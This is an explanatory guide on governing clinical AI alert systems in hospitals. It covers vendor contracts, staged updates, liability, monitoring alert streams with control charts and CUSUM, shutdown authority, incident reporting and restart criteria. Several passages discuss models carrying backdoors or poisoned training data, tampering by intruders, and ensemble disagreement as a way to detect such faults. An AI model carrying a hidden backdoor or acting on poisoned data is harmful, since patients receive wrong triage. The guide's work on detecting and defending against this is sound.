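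A hospital's data is hardest to delete after the vendor has trained a model on it. According to the guide, some of that data may remain in the model's weights even after the vendor has erased the original files. The vendor is unlikely to destroy a model that 100 other hospitals use. Refusing consent for training at the start is much easier than removing the data later.

### Releasing an update in stages

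A vendor can send an update to every customer at once (an immediate release), or send it to a few hospitals first and wait before sending it to the rest (a staged release).

Suppose a vendor that serves 100 hospitals releases a faulty update, and staff take two days to notice that it causes false alerts. If all 100 hospitals get the update at once, they have a combined 200 days of false alerts. If the vendor sends it to five hospitals and waits three days before updating the rest, only those five are affected, for a combined 10 days.

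This assumes that five hospitals would notice the fault as quickly as 100, but they probably would not if the fault were subtle. Suppose each hospital running the faulty version has a 1 in 200 chance per day of noticing it. Among 100 hospitals, someone would notice after about two days on average. Among five, there is only a 7% chance that anyone would notice during the three-day wait before the update goes to everyone. On average, the hospitals would have about 200 combined days of false alerts whether the update went to all of them at once or to five first.

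The wait is much more useful if someone is looking for changes. In Mass General Brigham's silent trial, the model flagged about 28 new patients per hospital per day, so five such hospitals would flag about 420 in three days. An update that raised that number by 20% would add 84 patients, about four times the normal random variation of 20. At a single hospital, it would add 17, only about twice the normal variation of 9. Real counts vary more than this, for example between weekdays and weekends.

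A better method is to run both versions on the same patients and send staff only the old version's alerts. Any difference in their alerts must come from the update, and no patient is exposed to a fault in the new version. The first five hospitals should also differ in size, settings and patients. If all five are large teaching hospitals, a fault that affects only small emergency departments may go unnoticed during the wait.

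### When the update is a security fix

Waiting is more dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw that intruders could use. In the same example, 95 hospitals would stay unprotected for three more days, a total of 285 hospital-days.

Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If 2% of updates are faulty in the way described above, staging avoids an average of 3.8 combined days of false alerts per update (2% of 190). The table compares this with the extra intrusions during the wait. All the figures are hypothetical.

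| Chance of an intrusion per unprotected hospital per day | Extra intrusions per staged update | Days of false alerts avoided per extra intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (nobody is known to be using the weakness) | 0.03 | 133 |
| 1 in 100 (attackers are already using it) | 2.85 | 1.3 |

In the first case the decision is close, since one intrusion can disrupt a hospital for weeks. In the second, the vendor should clearly release the fix at once. The guide's 72-hour notice period for security fixes would cause the same three-day delay, so the contract should allow a shorter period when attackers are already using a weakness.

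Vendors can avoid much of this dilemma by releasing security fixes separately from changes to the model. A fix that only closes a weakness should not change any patient's score, so the hospital can run a few thousand stored records through the old and new versions and check that the scores are identical. This may take only minutes. If the vendor has combined the fix with a retrained model, the scores will differ and the hospital cannot rely on this quick check.

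Even an urgent fix should go to a few computers first, if only for an hour. If CrowdStrike had released its faulty update this way, the crashes would have been obvious almost immediately.

### What a small hospital can obtain

A large health system may be able to negotiate all these terms, but a small hospital can rarely change a large vendor's standard contract and may have no lawyer who specialises in software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts and vendors that refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement among the sector's problems. It recommends a minimum set of questions for small and rural hospitals instead of the full assessment.

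If a small hospital can win only a few terms, the most valuable are probably notice of model changes, prompt warning of wrong scores, and the right to stop using the model without penalty. These cost the vendor little. The hospital can also ask for terms the vendor has given a larger customer, because the vendor's lawyers have already approved them.

Joint purchasing gives small hospitals more influence, since losing 20 customers matters more to a vendor than losing one. But if all 20 choose the same product, they also share its faults. The group could reduce this risk by negotiating common terms with two vendors and letting each hospital choose, although it would then bring each vendor fewer customers.

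Hospitals can also share testing. Suppose testing one update takes 40 hours of staff time and the vendor releases four a year. Twenty hospitals working separately would spend 3,200 hours a year. If one team tests each update for all of them and each hospital spends five hours per update checking its own settings, the total falls to 560 hours, or 28 per hospital. Each hospital still needs its own check, because a shared test cannot show that its laboratory results are going to the wrong field.

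A hospital with no say over updates can still require a bedside check before treatment and have staff regularly practice using a paper score. If the vendor refuses an important term, the people approving the purchase should record the refusal and consider limiting what the model's alerts can trigger.

### Who is liable when a false alert causes harm

Contracts can also affect who pays if a patient is harmed. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital should check its own contract for similar wording, especially if it instructs staff to act on every alert. In that case, the licence would leave decisions to clinicians while the hospital's own rules discouraged them from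 disagreeing with the model.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move more of the responsibility away from doctors. On 29 October 2026, it issued a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In such a clause, one side promises to cover the other's losses from a claim. The AMA argues that doctors do not control much of how AI is developed and deployed, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

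The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November and voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants protection for doctors who use a tool as intended, and laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product.

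The group making these proposals has an obvious interest in the outcome, and other groups also tend to favour rules that suit them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid imposing monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes a more even division, in which developers would answer for design, data, performance claims and disclosure of updates; hospitals for local testing, security and training; and clinicians for appropriate use. California's legislature has decided that hospitals and clinics will also answer for AI at the bedside, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026).

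The AMA's October framework for AI agents bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The table applies this principle to four hypothetical false alerts, though a court might decide differently.

| What led to the harm | Who could best have prevented it | Records to keep |
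|---|---|---|
| An update made the model misread a blood result | The vendor, and the hospital if it skipped its own test | Version history, test results from both |
| The hospital lowered the threshold without adding staff | The hospital | Log of settings, staffing plan |
| A protocol required fluids after every alert | The hospital | Protocol, vendor's instructions for use |
| A doctor followed an alert despite clear contrary signs at the bedside | The doctor, and the hospital if it discouraged disagreement | Clinical notes, reasons for accepting or rejecting alerts |

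The records matter because nobody can assign responsibility without knowing which version produced the alert and what data it used. Under the EU's AI Act, hospitals that use high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). That may be too short, since Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned model. Keeping logs for at least two years would be safer.

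The guide recommends that limits on liability protect both sides, but an equal limit can still favour the vendor. If each side's liability is capped at one year's fees of $100,000, a hospital facing a $5 million claim over a faulty update could recover only 2% of it from the vendor. The vendor's insurance may not be enough either. A $10 million policy could cover one hospital's claim, but if the same update harmed patients at 100 hospitals and the policy's limit applied to all claims together, each hospital would receive an average of only $100,000. The hospital should ask whether the policy's limit applies per claim or in total.

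## Watching the alert stream and switching it off

A contract can oblige a vendor to warn its customers about wrong scores, but a hospital may be the first customer to receive them. Its staff then have to notice that the alerts have changed, find out why, and decide whether to keep using them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift. A fault could last 12 months if a hospital checks only once a year, but one clinical informaticist interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that yearly checks were the first improvement, because about five years earlier nobody monitored anything.

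### What to record from the first day

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Alerts and patients, per ward and shift | A surge of alerts, or a silence |
| Share of alerts that staff confirm at the bedside | More false alerts, even if the total is steady |
| Missing, late or repeated inputs | A broken feed, or old data replayed |
| Model version, threshold and other settings | An update, or an unauthorised change |
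| Time from alert to response | Alert fatigue, or too few staff |

A count of alerts can look normal while the model's behaviour is changing, so the number of patients matters. In the 24-hospital study of sepsis alerts early in the pandemic, Wong and colleagues counted 911 alerts a day in the second week after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, which was within the range of the previous eight weeks (863 to 983). But the hospitals had fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%, and it reached 21% two weeks later.

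Problems with inputs often show up before anyone can measure accuracy. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Missing and delayed inputs were early signs of trouble, while measures based on patients' outcomes came late because staff took time to document those outcomes. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the data problems caused the decline in performance, but a hospital can still count missing values every hour with almost no effort.

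The log should also include alerts that the software silenced. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled the muting of repeat alerts from Epic's second sepsis model, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alert can mute a later true one, and a hospital that logs only the alerts its staff saw would not discover this.

The share of alerts that staff act on is easier to collect than the share they confirm. *Alert to Action* reports that the share acted on rose from 8.7% to 12.2% between March and September 2022 at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals, while the number of sepsis alerts fell. This is encouraging, but staff may act on an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis.

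Staff can also agree with the software more often because they check it less carefully. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked X-ray readers at two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI findings over three months. At one trust, the estimated chance that a reader would accept a finding rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers might have learned when to trust the software, or they might have stopped checking it carefully. Nobody had established the correct answers, so it is unclear which happened. A hospital should therefore have a second clinician examine a small random sample of flagged patients without seeing the first clinician's verdict.

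Logs are useless if the system deletes them too soon. Luis and colleagues lost part of one trust's monitoring data because the platform kept it for only 30 days.

### A control chart for one ward

A control chart shows whether a daily count is outside its normal range. Suppose a ward averages 18 alerts a day. If alerts occur independently at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

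$$18 + 3\sqrt{18} \approx 31$$

If a laboratory feed starts sending a value in the wrong unit and the ward gets 40 alerts the next day, the chart shows the problem at once. The lower limit is about 5, so staff should also call the engineers on a day with only 3 alerts.

An unchanged ward would reach 31 by chance about once in 300 days. A hospital with 20 such wards would get a false signal about every two weeks, which is tolerable if the first check takes only a few minutes. Real alerts tend to come in clusters, so the hospital should measure the spread during its silent trial. If the standard deviation were 6 instead of 4.2, the limit would have to be 36.

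The daily limit is poor at finding a slow rise. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better because it adds up small excesses. To detect a rise from 18 alerts a day to about 22, the ward can use the midpoint, 20. Each day it adds the number of alerts to a running total and subtracts 20. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero:

$$S_{\text{today}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{yesterday}} + \text{alerts today} - 20)$$

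A total above 20 is a signal. In an unchanged ward, a total this high occurs by chance roughly once a year. The table shows a hypothetical month in which the average number of daily alerts rises by one each week.

| Week | Average alerts a day | Busiest day | Running total at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 25 | 11 |
| 4 | 22 | 27 | 25 |

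No daily count comes near the limit of 31, but the running total passes 20 on the sixth day of week 4. With other random counts, the daily limit might also have caught the rise, but it would miss a rise like this a little more than half the time.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* likewise describes CUSUM as good at detecting small, gradual changes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that lowering the limit detects real changes sooner but gives more false signals.

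Even a CUSUM is slow to detect a sufficiently gradual rise. At 1% a month, the ward's average would take 11 months to pass 20. Comparing each quarter's total with the original baseline would probably reveal the rise in the third quarter, provided the patients had not changed. The baseline must stay fixed, because software that recalculates it every month would treat the rise as normal.

The NHS study used a more refined CUSUM, which adjusted for each patient's age and sex. It signalled a change in four types of X-ray finding, although neither vendor had updated its model. Luis and colleagues ran many charts without correcting for their number, so some of these signals may be due to chance. They also used stored X-rays, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The study shows that such monitoring is feasible, but it does not show that it protects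 patients.

### Finding the cause

Once a chart signals, staff can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the checks that protect patients soonest:

1. **More sick patients.** Examine a sample of the flagged patients. If the ward has half as many alerts again and staff confirm the same share, the patients have probably changed and the model is doing its job.
2. **A changed feed.** Look for missing, late or repeated values, and for alerts concentrated on one laboratory test, monitor type or gateway. Ask the laboratory about new analysers or reagent lots, both of which can shift results, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*.
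3. **A vendor update or new setting.** Compare the live version and settings with the approved ones. Then run stored records through the live model. If their scores have changed, so has the software.
4. **Drift.** If the software and feeds are unchanged, look for a gradual change in patients, treatment or record-keeping since the hospital tested the model.
5. **Tampering.** Compare suspicious values with the original device or laboratory record, and check which account last changed them.

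On a single ward, the first step takes more than a week, because staff confirm so few alerts that one week's figures could easily mislead. With 18 alerts a day and 14% confirmed, staff would confirm about 35 in two weeks. If alerts rose by half and the same share of the extra ones were real, they would confirm about 53.

The effects of drift are usually modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

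No pattern in the alerts proves tampering. A sudden change at midnight could be an intruder or a scheduled update, and a slow one could be poisoned training data or an ageing model. To tell them apart, staff need the records of who did what, which might show a threshold change that nobody requested or a breathing rate in the patient's record that the monitor never sent. The security team should therefore copy the logs as soon as the alert chart signals, even though tampering is the least likely cause, because a reinstallation may erase the evidence before staff have ruled out the other four.

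### What a comparison of hospitals adds

By pooling their alert counts, as in a staged release, hospitals can detect a change too small for one of them to see alone. If a vendor's update raised the number of flagged patients by 5%, a hospital that normally flags 28 a day would flag about 10 more in a week, which is less than the random variation of 14. Fifty such hospitals together would flag about 490 more, about five times the random variation of 99.

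Pooling data across hospitals also helps find the cause of a jump in alerts. A hospital that sees a jump will first suspect its own laboratory or patients. If every customer of the same vendor had a jump on the same day and hospitals with other products did not, the vendor is the obvious suspect. The comparison needs the hospitals with other products because a flu outbreak would raise alerts at all of them.

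Each hospital should compare its figures with its own baseline, since thresholds differ. It then needs to share only weekly totals, the number of patients, and the product's version and threshold. The NHS system worked this way, with each trust processing its own X-rays and sharing only summary figures that did not identify patients. Totals show a change in volume but not which patients it affects. Abtahi and colleagues note that American and European privacy law allows some security analysis of patient records, but that most institutions avoid large-scale analysis of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

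### Disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a more ambitious warning system called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). Several different models assess the same patient, and the system keeps their disagreements instead of averaging them. The hospital first measures how often the models normally disagree, then looks for changes in the pattern, such as a sudden increase in disagreement among patients of one age group.

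The models should include older versions of the hospital's own model and products from other vendors. If all the current models agree but differ from the old versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from the rest, it may have a fault or a backdoor.

Abtahi and colleagues call MEDLEY unvalidated. They have not measured how much computing it needs, how many alerts it would add, or how many of those would be false. For a rough calculation, suppose the models normally disagree about 4% of patients, within the 3% to 5% that Abtahi and colleagues give for radiologists. Reviewing those 40 patients in every 1,000 for ten minutes each would take almost seven hours. A backdoor that affected 5 more patients would not be noticeable in the total. If all 5 belonged to a group of 50, where 2 disagreements are normal, the resulting 7 would stand out. But a hospital that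 watched 20 such groups would see a cluster that large by chance about once in every 11,000 patients.

MEDLEY therefore seems better suited to an analyst who reviews patterns each month than to nurses, who would face another stream of mostly false alerts. It also requires several licences and may send patient data to more companies, each of which could lose it. It fails when all the models share a flaw or read the same false record.

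A hospital can keep the previous version of its model running silently alongside the current one at little cost. Comparing the two would expose a backdoor introduced by the latest update, but not one that was already there.

### Who may switch the alerts off

Marcus Schabacker, president of ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, told a conference in November 2026 that before introducing a tool, hospitals should settle who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the decisions to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back. The Health Sector Coordinating Council adds steps between full use and shutdown, such as limiting how often a system acts or what it can do. The table adapts these ideas to a hypothetical deterioration score.

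| Decision | Who may take it | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside one alert | The nurse or doctor at the bedside | The patient's condition contradicts it |
| Stop automatic calls to the response team | The team's leader on that shift | An hour with more calls than the team can answer |
| Hide all alerts, on one ward or everywhere | The clinical lead on duty | A known wrong input or version, or false alerts above the agreed limit |
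| Restart | The committee that approved the model | The tests described below |

The clinical lead should not need the vendor's permission or a committee meeting. Security staff who suspect an intruder should call the same person.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported getting too many alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the pause may have stopped some true alerts. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that a sepsis protocol designed for bacterial infections may not suit COVID-19.

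Hospitals should write the triggers down in advance. *AEGIS* describes software that applies preset limits to new versions of a model. In a test on public sepsis data, it rejected versions with sensitivity below 65% and flagged those from 65% to just under 66% for clinical review. Fixed limits make a bad result harder to excuse, but a gap of one percentage point between them is too small to be useful, given the margins of error in local tests.

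### Weighing lost alerts against false ones

Switching the model off loses its true alerts, but staff overwhelmed by false alerts miss some of the true ones anyway. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 patients, 20 were deteriorating, and the model raised 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Suppose staff can check at most 150 alerts, in no particular order, and a paper score would find 12 of the 20 patients.

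| Situation | Alerts | Alerts checked | Deteriorating patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works normally | 114 | 114 | 16 |
| False alerts rise to 184 | 200 | 150 | 12 |
| False alerts triple to 294 | 310 | 150 | About 8 |
| Model off, paper score in use | None from the model | None | 12 |

The hospital should switch the model off once false alerts nearly double, because beyond that point the paper score finds more patients than the model does. The table leaves out unneeded fluids and antibiotics, which are a reason to switch the model off sooner.

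A hospital has to tolerate a much worse model if its fallback, the paper score, is weak. If nurses are out of practice and the score finds only 5 of the 20 patients, the faulty model remains the better choice until false alerts reach 464.

If a fault instead blocks true alerts, staff should start the paper score immediately and keep any alerts that still prove correct at the bedside, because hiding the remaining alerts would not bring back the lost ones.

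### What staff do during a shutdown

When the model is off, nurses on a general ward can add up NEWS2 scores on paper and call the response team at the usual threshold. Radiologists can read scans in order of arrival, with a phone call for urgent ones. The alert screen should state clearly that the model is off, because staff could mistake an empty screen for a sign that every patient is stable.

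ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) ranks poor preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among the year's hazards. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff and the vendor talk through an imagined incident, before a system goes live and regularly afterwards. Evidence on how much these exercises help is hard to find, and talking through a shutdown does not show whether a night nurse can locate the paper charts.

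A ward can test that by hiding the alerts for two hours while a nurse outside the drill monitors the alerts and steps in if a patient is in danger. The hospital then records how long staff took to work out the first paper score, how many scores were right, and whether staff knew whom to call.

Patients the model has already flagged need a review. If the fault lasted three days on 20 wards, with 18 alerts per ward per day, there are 1,080 alerts to review, which would take 180 hours at ten minutes per alert. Doctors should start with patients still receiving treatment that began because of an alert, then review those whose alerts were confirmed only by reading the chart. Staff should mark the doubtful alerts in the record so that the next shift does not mistake them for diagnoses. If the fault could also have caused the model to miss emergencies, every patient on the affected wards needs a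 new set of observations.

If there is no sign of an intruder, the hospital can hide the alerts from staff and keep the model running, which helps engineers find the fault. Either way, the hospital should save the model file, settings, inputs, scores, access logs and network traffic before anyone repairs anything.

### Whom to tell

The wards and the response team need to know first, then the vendor. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also lists the authorities a US hospital may have to notify, including FDA, under its rules on harm involving medical devices, and the health department's Office for Civil Rights, if the incident exposed patient data. The hospital may not have to tell either agency about a false alert that a nurse corrects in time, so other hospitals might never hear of it.

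ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is meant to collect such cases. It has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972, and on 25 August 2026 ECRI extended it explicitly to AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient (ECRI, 2026). By November the network had begun to receive AI reports. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a safety risk. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable.

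In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly safety, quality and compliance leaders, 31% said they had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether they had encountered a wrong output. The small sample is weak evidence of how often errors occur, but hospitals cannot report errors they do not recognise, and they often fail to report those they do. About half of all patient safety events go unreported, according to federal figures in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

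A voluntary reporting network can still expose a vendor's fault. If 100 hospitals use the same faulty version, 10 notice the fault and half of those report it, ECRI receives five reports. That may be enough for ECRI to connect them if each report names the product, version and date.

Hospitals should report signs of an intruder to Health-ISAC, whose member health care organisations exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Members can use details such as a hostile network address or the fingerprint of an altered file to search their own systems within hours. In August, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) announced a cybersecurity work group whose leadership council includes Health-ISAC's chief security officer. The group plans to publish playbooks at the end of 2026 on attacks that use the most capable AI models. A hospital that cannot yet tell whether a problem is a fault or an attack should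 inform both ECRI and Health-ISAC, and correct the report later.

### What to show before restarting

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to define the conditions for an "all-clear" and to test a restored model again, even if it is an earlier version they had already approved. For a triage model, the committee could require four things:

- Engineers have found the cause, repaired it, and reproduced the fault on a copy of the system.
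- Stored records get the same scores as they did from the approved version.
- In a silent run of at least a week, the number of alerts per patient is back within its normal range.
- The threshold, the list of people who receive alerts and the "no score" message are all correct.

After someone tampers with the system, the hospital should also replace the stolen passwords, restore the model from a copy made before the intrusion, and have someone outside the affected team check the result.

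Sometimes nobody finds the cause. Keeping the model off means missing more deteriorating patients, because the paper score in the example above finds 4 fewer per 1,000 than a working model. The committee could then restart the alerts on one ward, without automatic calls and with a bedside check for each alert, and set a date to decide whether to extend them to other wards or replace the product.
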